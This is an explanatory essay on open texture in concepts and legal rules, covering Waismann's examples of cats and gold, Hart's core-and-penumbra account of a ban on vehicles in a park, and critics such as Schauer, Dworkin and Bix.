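# Open texture, core and penumbra in legal and other rules

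## Why rules in general words meet unclear cases

Open texture is the standing possibility that a case will arise for which the existing rules for using a concept give no answer. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945, when he argued that no definition of an empirical concept can provide for every case. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, applied it to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He had already used "core" for the cases to which a rule plainly applies and "penumbra" for those where it is unclear whether the rule applies. His example, a ban on vehicles in a park, plainly covers a car, but whether it covers roller skates is debatable. The same difficulty also arises in house rules, insurance policies and the instructions people write for software.

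### Rules for classes of cases

No legislature can give each citizen a separate order for each occasion. Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*, that social control in any large group must therefore rely mainly on general rules about classes of people, acts, things and circumstances. Such rules work only because ordinary people can recognise which particular things belong to a class without asking an official each time.

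Hart compares two fathers who want their sons to behave properly in church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat at the door and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to guess which details matter, such as which hand he uses, how slowly he moves, whether the hat goes under the seat, and whether he can put it back on inside. The first boy has words that pick out the relevant act, and he can apply the rule to himself. Legislation resembles the first father's method, while precedent, the use of a court's earlier decision as a model for later ones, resembles the second's.

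The spoken rule removes most of the guesswork, but not all of it. Suppose the first boy arrives with the hood of his coat up, or in a cycling helmet, or with a bandage round his head. The word "hat" no longer settles the matter, so he has to ask whether his case is close enough to the ordinary one, which is roughly what the second boy had to ask all along. Hart concluded that the gap between rule and example is narrower than it looks, because in unclear cases the words of a rule do little more than identify the plain case as an example to reason from.

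### Generality, ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

Writers on law often conflate several different features of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the word "child" to distinguish three of them.

A word is general when it covers many different things, as "child" covers both boys and girls. Generality alone does not make a word unclear. "Prime number", for example, covers infinitely many numbers and has no doubtful cases.

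An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Child", for example, can mean a person's offspring, of any age, or a young person. An argument that switches between these meanings fails, as in "No child should work, everyone is somebody's child, so nobody should work." The speaker can easily resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning she intended.

A word is vague when its present use has no sharp boundary. Even once we take "child" to mean "young person", childhood ends on no particular day, and someone in their late teens may be neither clearly a child nor clearly not one. The speaker cannot settle the matter by saying what she meant, because ordinary usage has no exact line for her to have meant. A legislature can draw a line, such as the eighteenth birthday, but it then gives the word a special meaning for its own purposes.

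The classic illustration is the puzzle of the heap, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to Eubulides of Miletus, around 400 BCE. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap still leaves a heap. Repeating that step eventually leads to the false conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. Philosophers still disagree about how to resolve the puzzle. Some hold that there is a sharp boundary nobody can know, while others deny that one exists. Both views allow for clear cases. Bertrand Russell argued in 1923 that some men are certainly bald and others certainly not, even though we may be unsure about some.

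Open texture affects even words that have caused no trouble so far. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains this with an example from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. Suppose we could state exactly what makes a bird a goldfinch, and a creature that met every condition then exploded in front of us. Austin argued that we would not know what to say. The word "goldfinch" would have become unclear because of an event nobody had imagined, not because anyone had been careless with it. A statute protecting goldfinches would become uncertain at the same moment.

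Open texture in Waismann's sense differs in practice from vagueness, because people can usually foresee the trouble a vague term will cause. Someone drafting a law that requires headlights after dark knows that people will argue about dusk, and can write "thirty minutes after sunset" instead. The same drafter cannot provide for a case nobody has thought of. Schauer complains that a generation of law professors used "open texture" as a smart synonym for vagueness. He partly blames Hart, who wrote of "vagueness or 'open texture'" without making clear whether he meant one thing or two. Hart's chapter does stretch the term to cover any point at which a rule's application proves indeterminate. Waismann's narrower sense is more useful because it picks out the cases that careful drafting cannot reach.

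### Core and penumbra

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, argued that a general word must have some standard instance that nobody doubts. Without one, people could not use the word to communicate, let alone to regulate conduct. Around this "core of settled meaning" lies a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instance but lack others or have additional ones. Under the rule about hats in church, a bowler is in the core, while the hood of a coat is in the penumbra because it covers the head but is not a separate article that the wearer can hang on a peg. Whoever has to classify the hood, in Hart's words, "must make a decision which is not dictated to him".

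A penumbra can include doubts the drafter foresaw, such as those about dusk, and doubts nobody foresaw. Its edge is also unclear, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a case is open to reasonable disagreement. These doubts don't show how much of the law is unclear. Court cases are a poor sample for judging that, because people seldom pay lawyers to argue about plain cases. Karl Llewellyn, an American law professor, wrote in 1930 that litigated cases are to the mass of disputes what homicidal mania or sleeping sickness is to normal life.

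American constitutional lawyers use "penumbra" differently, for rights that the Constitution does not list but that judges infer from those it does. Justice William O. Douglas made this usage famous in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), in which the Supreme Court found a right to privacy on this basis.

### Precise rules and standards

The size of a rule's penumbra depends partly on how legislators write the rule. A speed limit is fairly precise, because once we know how fast the car was going, there is rarely anything left to argue about. A standard sets an evaluative test, such as "drive with due care", and the person applying it must work out what it requires in the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* points out that traffic law typically needs both rules and standards, because no single measurement can cover all the ways of driving dangerously.

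Hart uses the duty of due care to show why rules in general words meet unclear cases. Anyone can list typical precautions, such as stopping, looking and listening where traffic is likely. But looking is useless where it would not reveal the danger, and stopping may do more harm than good if a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. The duty is to take precautions that prevent serious harm without sacrificing too much else that people care about, and nobody can strike that balance beforehand for every road and every journey. A legislature can, however, forbid killing outright, with a short list of exceptions such as self-defence, because very few circumstances change our view of how much a life matters.

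Under a standard such as "due care", a driver may learn only from a court, after the event, what was required of her. For a time in the 1990s, Montana's speed rule set no number and required only "reasonable" and "prudent" driving; the state's Supreme Court struck it down in 1998. Schauer treats such wording as all penumbra and doubts that the language alone yields any clear cases. Hart thought that even a requirement to charge "fair" prices has plain violations, such as a charge that holds the public to ransom for a vital service, although he added that such extremes seldom occur in practice. Hart seems right that there are plain violations, since nobody would call driving at 150 miles an hour through fog prudent.

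Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher and Hart's best-known critic, denied that standards are vague at all. He held that people apply "careless", unlike "heap", by constructing a theory of what drivers owe one another, and that this theory will provide whatever line they need. *Law and Language* answers with a legal version of the heap puzzle. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber does not make a tyre bald. It seems to follow that no tyre ever goes bald, and that nobody can drive carelessly by driving on bald tyres. The conclusion is absurd, yet no sensible theory of careful driving will identify the molecule that makes the difference. A rule setting a minimum tread depth would remove nearly all the doubt. The puzzle shows that standards have borderline cases like other vague expressions, but it does not refute Dworkin's other point, that arguments over "careless"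 are mostly about how people ought to drive.

### Positivism, natural law, formalism and rule scepticism

Four positions in legal philosophy recur in arguments over unclear cases. Legal positivism, as used here, is the view that there is no necessary connection between what the law is and what it ought to be, so a wicked statute can still be valid law. Hart was a positivist, though he counted at least five meanings of the word.

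Natural law theory holds that law has an inherent moral element. In the strong version, which Schauer finds in Cicero and Blackstone, an unjust law is not law. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, defended a milder version concerned with the procedures by which people make and apply law.

Formalism, usually a hostile label, means treating the words of a rule as if they settled every case and left the judge no choice. Rule sceptics take the opposite view, that rules settle much less than lawyers pretend, and some say the law is whatever the courts decide. The sceptics Hart had in mind were the American legal realists, a loose group of the 1930s who contrasted what courts did with the logical language judges used to explain it.

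Hart argued that rules keep a core of clear cases, in which people apply them every day without moral argument or free choice. This was his reply to two objections based on the penumbra. One is that a judge who cannot deduce from the rule whether a hood is a hat must rely on some idea of what the rule ought to require, which seems to bring morality into the law. The other is the sceptic's, that the judge simply has a choice.

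Schauer defends a respectable version of formalism, in which a legal system may accept the bad results that clear words sometimes produce so that judges and police officers don't rewrite rules whenever they think they know better. In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) argues that common-law judges may add an exception to a rule when a hard case comes up, but nothing in the nature of rules requires every legal system to allow this. He therefore rejects Hart's claim that legal rules always remain open to exceptions nobody can list in advance, and that this openness belongs to law itself, in addition to the openness of its language.

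### Three questions for a disputed case

With any unclear case, it helps to ask what makes the case unclear, who settles it, and whether better drafting would have prevented it.

In the English case *Garner v Burr* (1951), Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and pulled it along a road behind his tractor. A statute made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle, but the appeal court reversed their decision.

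A case may be unclear because of the rule's words, its purpose (the aim it serves), or an event that nobody foresaw. "Vehicle" is an odd word for a poultry shed. The Lord Chief Justice relied on purpose, reasoning that Parliament wanted to protect road surfaces and that iron wheels damage a road whatever they carry. The opposing principle was that a criminal statute should punish only what it unequivocally forbids. Sometimes the words are clear and only the purpose raises doubt. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf discussed a law against drawing blood in the streets and a surgeon who performs an emergency operation there. The surgeon certainly draws blood, but it is doubtful whether anyone should punish him for it.

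Who settles the case matters because people who understand English equally well, as the magistrates and the appeal judges did, can disagree. Hart would have said that the court has discretion in a case like Burr's, meaning that the rule does not dictate its choice. Dworkin thought that there is virtually always a right answer for the judge to find. If Hart is correct, the result is awkward for Burr, because the law had not clearly made his conduct an offence until the court convicted him of it.

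Parliament could have written "anything on wheels that a motor vehicle draws", which is close to how the Lord Chief Justice read the statute. That wording would have covered the chicken coop, but left it unclear whether a log on rollers counts. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, hoped for a code so precise and complete that judges would almost never face such gaps. Hart thought that even rules of interpretation could only reduce the uncertainty, because they too must be written in general words.

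## Waismann's cat and gold: concepts that no definition completes

Waismann argued that nobody can completely define even "cat" or "gold", whereas Bentham's hope for a complete code assumes that a patient enough drafter could define all its words. Waismann was attacking a theory of meaning, not writing about legal drafting. His *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted 1968) was a reply to the philosopher Donald MacKinnon at a symposium in July 1945, and he warned his audience that he had time only to outline two or three questions.

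### Meaning as a method of checking

Waismann came from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted philosophy to meet scientific standards. The Circle's best-known doctrine was the verification principle, which Moritz Schlick, its leader and Waismann's teacher, stated in 1936: "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." On this view, "there is a cat next door" has a meaning because we know how to find out whether it is true, while a sentence has none if no observation could bear on it. As Thornton shows in *Closing In on Open Texture* (2023), Waismann had stated the principle in almost the same words in a German paper of 1930, so he was attacking a position he had once held.

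In its strict form, the principle requires a check that could settle the matter for good. General laws cannot meet this requirement because, as Karl Popper had pointed out in the 1930s, no number of observations proves a law, while a single contrary one refutes it. Statements about particular things seemed more likely to meet it. Some philosophers hoped to translate each of them, without loss of meaning, into statements about what an observer would see, hear and feel. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, takes this translation programme to be Waismann's target. If it worked, checking for a cat would mean going through a complete list of experiences.

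### The cat next door

Waismann imagines checking the statement that there is a cat in the next room by going in and seeing one. He asks whether he must also touch it, pat it and get it to purr, and whether he could then be certain that the statement was true. Suppose the creature later grows to a gigantic size, or dies and, under certain conditions, comes back to life. He could say that a new species had appeared, or that this was a cat with extraordinary properties. English speakers have never had to choose, and nothing they have said or done makes either answer correct.

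If the cat turns out to be a clockwork toy, we made an ordinary mistake and the statement was false. With the giant creature, however, we could know every fact about its body and history and still not know what to call it. Waismann does not always separate these two problems, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) criticises him for mixing points about what we can know with points about what words mean. His argument needs the points about meaning, because a sceptic could say that our next observation might surprise us even if "cat" had complete rules of use. That is an old doubt about evidence and has little to do with concepts.

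Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define open texture more exactly and without relying on verification. A predicate P, such as "is a cat", has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to *a*. The object need only be possible, so no giant cat has to exist. According to Imocrante and Zanetti (2020), in *Why Open Texture?*, it is determined that a word applies to an object only if speakers' thoughts and practices fix conditions for applying the word and the facts about the object show that it meets them. We have all the facts about the giant cat, but speakers have never fixed the conditions.

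### Why descriptions stay incomplete

Waismann expected gaps of this kind because he thought we can never finish describing the things our terms apply to. He concluded that we cannot finish defining those terms, and so cannot finish verifying a statement that uses them. His example was his own right hand. He could state its size, shape and colour, then its tissue, the chemistry of its bones and its cells, and there would always be more to add. By contrast, once we give the lengths of a triangle's three sides, anything we add either follows from them or contradicts them.

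Imocrante and Zanetti fill in a missing step by noting that a complete description of cats would supply conditions that all cats and only cats meet. Without one, a case may always arise that our partial list leaves undecided. They then find a difficulty in explaining why we can't complete the description. If the reason is that the words in it are themselves open-textured, the explanation is circular.

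The example of the hand suggests a better answer, that things have more features than any definition can list. But this is only part of the explanation Waismann needs, because a definition can leave out most of a thing's features and still be clear. For example, no discovery about an object's colour will make us unsure whether it "weighs more than five kilograms". An unlisted feature makes a word's application unclear only when that feature matters to the people who use the word. Whenever we use "cat", we assume that cats do not grow to the size of a house or revive after death, although nobody has put this in a definition. Shapiro and Roberts call such assumptions presuppositions, and suggest that open texture often comes to light when one of them fails.

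### Gold and the extra clause

Gold looks like a harder case for Waismann, because chemists have defined it. He took the definition by spectrum, the characteristic pattern of lines in an element's light. He then imagined someone finding a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it but emits a new sort of radiation. Waismann expected the objection that such things do not happen. He agreed, but replied that they might, and that this possibility is enough to show that the definition is incomplete.

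Adding clauses to a definition deals only with surprises that have already happened. Suppose we decide that the new substance is not gold, and redefine gold as whatever has the right spectrum, passes the chemical tests and does not emit the new radiation. The next sample might meet all those conditions but shrink by half whenever somebody leaves the room. If we add a clause about shrinking, we might then find a sample that keeps its size but sometimes floats.

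A broader clause would require that the sample have no other abnormal properties. But that clause is only as definite as our idea of what is abnormal for gold, which the strange sample has put in doubt. Waismann noticed the same problem with scientific predictions, which hold only if no disturbing factors are present. Nobody can replace that proviso with a complete list of factors.

We could also make the spectrum the sole test for gold. That would settle the case of the shrinking sample, but we would be deciding in ignorance, and a jeweller who had accepted the sample as payment would have good reason to ask chemists to reconsider. Strange cases could also arise for "spectrum" itself, since one observer might see the lines of gold in a sample while another saw the lines of lead. Because the spectrum test does settle the shrinking sample, Waismann seems to go too far if he means that a definition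 can never give an answer in a strange case. The example does support his more careful statement that definitions of such terms are always open to correction.

Less fanciful cases have already occurred. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, so nobody needed a rule for cases where they were different women. Medical technology has now made such cases possible, and a third woman may bring the child up. A statute that gives a child its mother's nationality could have been clear when the legislature passed it but be unclear for some children now. People can deal with this by deciding in favour of one of the women, by letting the word's meaning vary with context, or by coining terms such as "gestational mother".

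Waismann unintentionally gave another example. In a 1950 paper, he used "A planet is a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock example of a simple definition. Astronomers have since stopped classifying Pluto as a planet, although it revolves round the sun, and they now speak of planets that revolve round other stars.

### The possibility of vagueness

Waismann called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness". Chemists can tell which of the samples they have are gold, so "gold" is not vague in the way "heap" is, but a sample could always turn up that they are unsure how to classify. Ogleznev argues that the possibility of vagueness is not a kind of vagueness, just as the possibility of making a mistake is not a kind of mistake.

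More exact rules can remove vagueness, as "thirty minutes after sunset" does for "after dark", but they can't remove open texture, because nobody knows what will raise the next doubt. Imocrante and Zanetti borrow an example from the philosopher Fenner Tanswell in which the word "bald" has both problems. Suppose we fix the number of hairs below which a person counts as bald. Then someone arrives with two heads, one with a full set of hair and the other with none. The rule doesn't determine whether to count the hairs on both heads together or on each head separately.

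The word "vagueness" is misleading here, because the two-headed person is not a borderline case in the way that a man with thinning hair is. No series of small steps, like losing one hair at a time, leads to a second head. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* rejects both Waismann's phrase and his account of a vague word as one that people use in a fluctuating way. The formal definition of open texture, however, is too broad. In *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, Shapiro (2025) concedes that it may also cover ordinary borderline cases, but adds that cases of open texture typically arise unexpectedly. This distinction is loose, but it does separate the two heads from the thinning hair.

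### Porous concepts and a vanishing chair

Waismann called the idea *Porosität der Begriffe*, "the porosity of concepts". William Kneale, who also spoke at the symposium, suggested "open texture" as the English term. The German term suits Waismann's picture of gaps through which doubt seeps in. Thornton argues that the English term did real harm because it leaves out "of concepts", so legal writers felt free, after Hart borrowed it, to speak of the open texture of law in general. This argument attributes a lot to the translation. Waismann himself thought Kneale's phrase a good one, and Hart's note on it cited Waismann's paper, where readers could see that the term was about concepts.

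The idea also owes a great deal to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In 1928 Schlick proposed a book on Wittgenstein's philosophy, and Waismann worked on it with Wittgenstein until 1936. Section 80 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a chair that vanishes when someone goes to fetch it, reappears so that he can touch it, and then vanishes again. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules ready for deciding if such a thing is a chair. In Waismann's paper, a friend across the room disappears as Waismann goes to shake his hand and reappears a few seconds later, and Waismann asks almost the same question about rules. The likeness is no coincidence, since Waismann had seen drafts of the *Investigations* and heard Wittgenstein present related ideas.

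Waismann inferred from his example that we can never conclusively verify that the friend is there. Wittgenstein asked whether we miss the extra rules when we use the word "chair", and plainly thought that we don't. Both can be right, but Wittgenstein's question is a useful check on Waismann's conclusion, because people can use the word to buy and sell chairs without having rules for chairs that vanish.

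### Whether mathematical concepts are closed

Waismann claimed open texture for most empirical concepts. He said mathematical concepts had a "closed texture", but that we may still be unable to verify a statement that uses them. One of his examples was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody could verify this by checking the even numbers one at a time, because there are infinitely many, but we will never find a number that leaves us unsure whether it is even.

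Shapiro, a philosopher of mathematics, thinks the exemption is too broad. Even Waismann's example, "triangle", is doubtful in a space whose curvature varies from place to place, because it is unclear what counts as a straight side there. "Euclidean triangle" is a better candidate for a closed concept.

His main example is "polyhedron", whose history he takes from Imre Lakatos's book *Proofs and Refutations*. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler noticed that in familiar solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube, for instance, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, and 16 − 24 + 12 is 4.

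Mathematicians could treat the hollow cube as a counterexample to Euler's claim or deny that it was a polyhedron. They had proved theorems about polyhedra since antiquity without a definition that settled whether such shapes counted. Some dismissed the shapes as monsters. Others restricted Euler's claim to simple convex solids, or looked for a more general theorem that would also cover the hollow cube. Shapiro holds that there was no fact about whether the hollow cube was a polyhedron until mathematicians decided.

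He finds a more recent case in the word "computable", as mathematicians used it in the 1930s. Some functions have no value for certain inputs, as when we divide by zero. Mathematicians had not settled whether a method for computing such a function must report that there is no value, or may run for ever without an answer. The current definition allows it to run for ever, and at least two philosophers still think this is wrong.

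In these cases mathematicians closed the concept themselves, long after they had begun to use it. Shapiro and Roberts (2021), in *Open Texture and Mathematics*, connect mathematics' demand for rigorous proof with its resistance to open texture. Vecht, in *Open texture clarified*, exempts from open texture only mathematical concepts with algebraic definitions, which specify things purely by their relations to one another. Waismann's own view may have been similar. Imocrante and Zanetti quote a passage in which he treats "integer" and "rational number" as sharply defined but "number" as the name of a loose family of concepts, to which mathematicians had added members over the centuries.

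### Whether nature settles what counts as gold

Margalit, in *Open Texture* (1979), reduces Waismann's argument to a few steps. We cannot envisage every possible state of affairs, so no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all of them. We therefore cannot conclusively verify sentences containing such terms, and conclusive verification is the wrong test of meaning. Margalit remarks in a note that nobody defends the strict verification principle any more, so the argument's interest now lies in its first step. That step is weaker than it looks, because a rule can cover cases that its makers never envisaged. For example, a sign that reads "Nobody taller than two metres may enter" applies to people born after the sign was painted.

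In the 1970s, the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam described how "gold" might apply to unforeseen cases too. On their view, the word refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples that people normally call gold, not to whatever passes a list of tests. This holds whether or not anyone yet knows what that nature is. It turned out to be atomic number 79, meaning 79 protons in each nucleus. Waismann's radiating substance is gold with a surprising property if its nuclei have 79 protons, and otherwise it only resembles gold. Chemists count gold-198, a radioactive isotope that emits beta particles and gamma rays, as gold.

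The objection seems right about gold, at least as Waismann described the case. He inferred too quickly that a case nobody had provided for has no answer. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they give reasons to doubt that it could remove open texture altogether.

Kripke and Putnam's account works only where nature has the divisions it relies on. A lump whose proton count depended on who did the counting would raise the same kind of doubt about defining gold by "atomic number 79" as the new radiation raised about defining it by its spectrum. Chemists don't need to allow for such a lump, because they study a world with our laws of nature, and biologists need to consider only creatures with an evolutionary history something like that of life on earth. Shapiro and Roberts therefore distinguish clarity from precision. A precise term has a definite application in every conceivable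 situation, and they doubt that many words outside mathematics are precise. A clear term is defined well enough for the situations in which people use it, which is sufficient for most purposes.

They also ask who intends a word as the name of a natural kind, and how anyone could tell. How people sort things depends on their purpose. A cook puts tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist puts them with oranges. Putnam agreed that importance depends on our interests, but he gave the most weight to what a thing is made of. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court classed tomatoes as vegetables for an import duty, as a cook would, while accepting that botanists class them as fruit.

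It is also hard to say whether "gold" meant "atomic number 79" all along. Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitive that chemists have had the same concept throughout. In a later series of papers, though, Waismann came to doubt that such questions have sharp answers. He asked whether "time" changed its meaning when people learned to measure it, and replied that "meaning" is too blurred for a definite answer.

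"Mother" gives Waismann a stronger case than "gold" does. When one woman produces the egg, another carries the child and a third brings it up, no research into their underlying nature will show which of them the word refers to. Words for artefacts, such as "chair", "house" and "car", have no hidden nature for science to discover either, and Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitive that these are open-textured. Many of the words in everyday rules are of this sort, including "hat", since science can't settle whether the hood of a coat is one.

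## Hart's rule against vehicles in the park

Hart's best-known example concerns another everyday word, "vehicle". Thornton points out that Hart first used the example in print in 1955, in a paper about the sense in which legal rules are vague. In that paper he compared it with a dispute that had reached the House of Lords in 1897, over whether a floating metal structure that could not propel itself was a ship. The answer determined whether anyone could claim payment for salvaging it. The example became famous after Hart repeated it in a lecture at Harvard in 1957, which he published the following year.

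### Why a rule needs plain cases

Besides roller skates, Hart asked whether the ban covered bicycles, toy cars and aeroplanes. Each resembles a car, which the ban clearly covers, in some ways and differs from it in others. A bicycle carries a person on wheels but has no engine. An aeroplane has an engine, wheels and seats, but people don't use it to travel along paths.

Hart thought that a rule needs a plain case, writing that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". If people did not agree that at least some things were vehicles, a driver who read a sign banning vehicles from the park would not learn what to do with his car, and a park keeper who stopped him could not explain what he had done wrong.

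The argument shows that a working rule has some plain cases. It doesn't show how many there are, or that the word's meaning makes them plain, which Hart took for granted in 1958.

### Choosing in the penumbra

A judge could set out the case of the car as a deduction. Nobody may take a vehicle into the park, a car is a vehicle, and so nobody may take a car into the park. The conclusion follows from the premises, but we know from English usage, not from logic, that a car is a vehicle. Usage doesn't settle whether roller skates are vehicles, so the judge must decide how to classify them before she can deduce an answer. Hart joked that the toy car cannot speak up and declare itself a vehicle for the purpose of the rule. He concluded that the judge has discretion and must take responsibility for the practical results of her choice.

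A judge who must choose whether the rule covers a new case can still have good reasons for her choice. According to Hart in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, she must ask whether the new case resembles the plain one "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, compares roller skates with cars. Both make noise and endanger other people, but roller skates do so much less, and they don't pollute the air. Which of these facts are relevant depends partly on the rule's aim. If the park authority wanted clean air, roller skates hardly matter, but if it wanted quiet, they matter a little. Two sensible judges could weigh the same facts and disagree, which is why Hart called the result a choice even when it is reasonable.

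Hart argued that a judge who asks what the rule ought to cover is not necessarily bringing morality into the law, because "ought" implies some standard, but not necessarily a moral one. A poisoner whose victim has survived may think that he ought to have given her a second dose. Under the Nazis, a judge sentencing a critic of the regime could ask which penalty would best frighten the public, and his decision would be intelligent and purposeful but not moral.

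Hart also considered a proposal to count the aims behind a rule as part of the law, so that a judge who consults them finds the answer rather than making it. He thought nobody could refute this proposal, because it is an invitation to change what we mean by a legal rule. He declined it because it treats every case as being in the penumbra. Even the ban on cars could then be reconsidered whenever social policy seemed to favour allowing them. Dworkin, who later attacked Hart's account of discretion, held a view much like the one Hart declined.

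Hart's step from unclear words to discretion is too quick, however. Flores (2011), in *H. L. A. Hart's Moderate Indeterminacy Thesis Reconsidered*, sets out Hart's reasoning that law is open-textured because it is expressed in language and all language is open-textured. He objects that a legal system may have ways of dealing with unclear words that don't depend on language alone. For example, a court might follow the principle raised in *Garner v Burr*, that a criminal law punishes only what it unequivocally forbids. The court would then acquit the skater without deciding whether roller skates are vehicles. Hart could answer that "unequivocally" will raise doubts of its own, as any rule of interpretation does. So judges probably have some discretion, but less than the unclear words alone would suggest. Flores would allow them only a weak discretion, to interpret the law but not to make it.

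Clear words can leave choices open too. Flores compares Hart with the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who gave the example of an official whose superior orders him to arrest someone. The order may be clear about whom to arrest, but the official must still decide when, where and how.

### Two handicaps of rule-makers

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart adds an argument that does not depend on unclear words. He imagines a world with a limited number of features, where we know all of them and every way they can combine. Legislators there could decide every possible case beforehand, so judges would never have to choose. Hart says we can't do this because "we are men, not gods" and have two handicaps. The first is relative ignorance of fact, since nobody knows what combinations of circumstances the future will bring. This leads to the second, relative indeterminacy of aim, since people haven't decided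 what they want in situations they have never considered.

The people who made the park rule had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and decided that peace and quiet in the park was worth excluding them. They had not considered a child's electrically propelled toy car. Their wish for quiet does not settle whether to exclude the toy, because they had weighed quiet only against the convenience of motorists. When a child arrives with such a car, somebody has to decide whether a little more quiet is worth the disappointment of children. That decision will make the aim of the rule more definite and settle whether a toy car is a "vehicle" for the purposes of this rule.

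Appealing to a rule's purpose when its words are unclear doesn't readily settle the toy car case, because the purpose is unclear too. Bix suggests that Hart reaches this conclusion too quickly. Hart infers what the rule-makers wanted from the plain cases of the words they used. He doesn't advise the judge to read the records of their debate, or to ask what they would have said if someone had mentioned the toy. Such inquiries would sometimes help. If everyone in the debate had complained only about engine noise, a silent toy would be an easy case. But if the rule-makers would have split evenly on whether to allow the toy, there is no further fact about what they wanted as a group, and Hart is right that somebody has to choose.

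Bix also notices that Hart writes of what "we" decide and what "our" aim is, as if the people who make a rule also apply it. That is true of a parent who sets a bedtime and later has to decide whether it applies on a birthday. But a judge usually applies rules that other people made, so she needs a reason to think the choice is hers. Whether she has one depends on how power is divided between courts and legislatures, which can't be inferred from Hart's two handicaps.

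### Settling cases now or later

Hart thought we should not want a rule so detailed that it settles every case beforehand. One way to write such a rule is to list the features of a plain case, then apply the rule to everything that has them and to nothing else. Hart describes this method as settling questions "in advance, but also in the dark". He suggested that the list for "vehicle" might be normal use on land, the capacity to carry a person, and the capacity to propel itself. This rule would ban an electric toy car that a child can ride in, but allow bicycles and aeroplanes. It would also ban an electric wheelchair, although a park authority that wanted quiet would hardly want to keep out a disabled visitor.

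Lawyers take the method furthest when they give a word the same meaning in every rule of the legal system, which Hart calls the jurists' "heaven of concepts". If a bicycle counted as a vehicle under a rule about lights on the road, it would also have to count as one under the park rule, although the two rules are largely unrelated.

Looser wording lets someone decide whether the rule covers a wheelchair once the case arises and its facts are known. Hart therefore saw some open texture as an advantage, but he did not want to leave everything open. He thought every legal system has to balance two needs. People need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official, and officials need room to decide questions that nobody can properly assess until they arise.

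The right balance depends on the subject. It hardly matters which side of the road people drive on as long as they all know which it is, and few circumstances would justify an exception. The formalities for transferring land are similar. Dangers at work, however, vary so much between industries that a legislature may require "safe systems" in general terms and let a regulator who knows each industry write the detailed rules, preferably before anyone faces a penalty. Hart thought courts do the same kind of work when they decide doubtful cases under an ordinary rule.

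Bix concludes that Hart had not proved from the nature of language that judges must have discretion. Hart admitted that judges could interpret rules so rigidly that they had no discretion, and argued that the results would be bad. Bix's reading seems correct, and it makes Hart's conclusion easier to dispute. The wheelchair example shows that rigid rules can have bad results, but when officials have discretion, visitors can't be sure what the rule allows and must trust the people who make the exceptions. A park authority could also keep its rigid definition and amend it after the first complaint, which would help later wheelchair users but not the one who complained.

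### Between formalism and rule scepticism

Hart disagreed with the common criticism that formalist judges use too much logic, because logic doesn't tell anyone how to interpret "vehicle". He thought their mistake was to fix the word's meaning without regard to the consequences. A judge may do this by adopting a list of features like the one above, borrowing a meaning from another branch of law, or taking whatever meaning would first occur to an ordinary person.

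Hart doubted that many judges did this blindly. A judge may choose the most obvious meaning in a criminal case because she thinks it fairer to the defendant, and that is itself a social policy. Hart thought many of the American decisions that critics called mechanical were deliberate choices in favour of conservative policies.

Hart gave more space to the rule sceptics, who said that judges are not bound by rules. He suggested that some of them were disappointed absolutists, who had expected rules to settle everything and decided that there were none when they found that rules did not. Hart replied that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." If we have promised to visit a friend and someone falls dangerously ill that day and needs our help, we may break the promise, but it doesn't follow that there was never a rule about keeping promises.

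Other sceptics pointed out that judges often decide by intuition and look for a rule afterwards. Hart replied that a chess player may also move a piece without thinking about the rules. We can tell she is following them because she would cite them if someone challenged her move, and would object if her opponent broke them. Hart accepted that some judges may only pretend to follow rules, but thought that most really follow them.

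Hart answers a more difficult argument, that the law must be whatever the highest court says it is because nobody can overrule that court. He compares the court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's decision is final, but he is still supposed to apply the scoring rule, and he can apply it wrongly. If the score were whatever he chose, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". By the same reasoning, if the highest court ruled that an ordinary car was not a vehicle, it would settle the driver's case but misapply the rule.

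The scorer example shows that a final decision need not be correct. It applies only where there is a correct answer, so it supports Hart's view of the core, but judges still have discretion in the penumbra. Hart thought that English lawyers tended to exaggerate how much rules settle, and American lawyers how much rules leave open.

### Whether this is Waismann's idea

Hart borrowed the term "open texture" from Waismann, but his examples are far more ordinary than Waismann's gigantic cat. Bix remarks that Hart's legislators just happened to be thinking about cars and could easily have thought of roller skates or golf carts.

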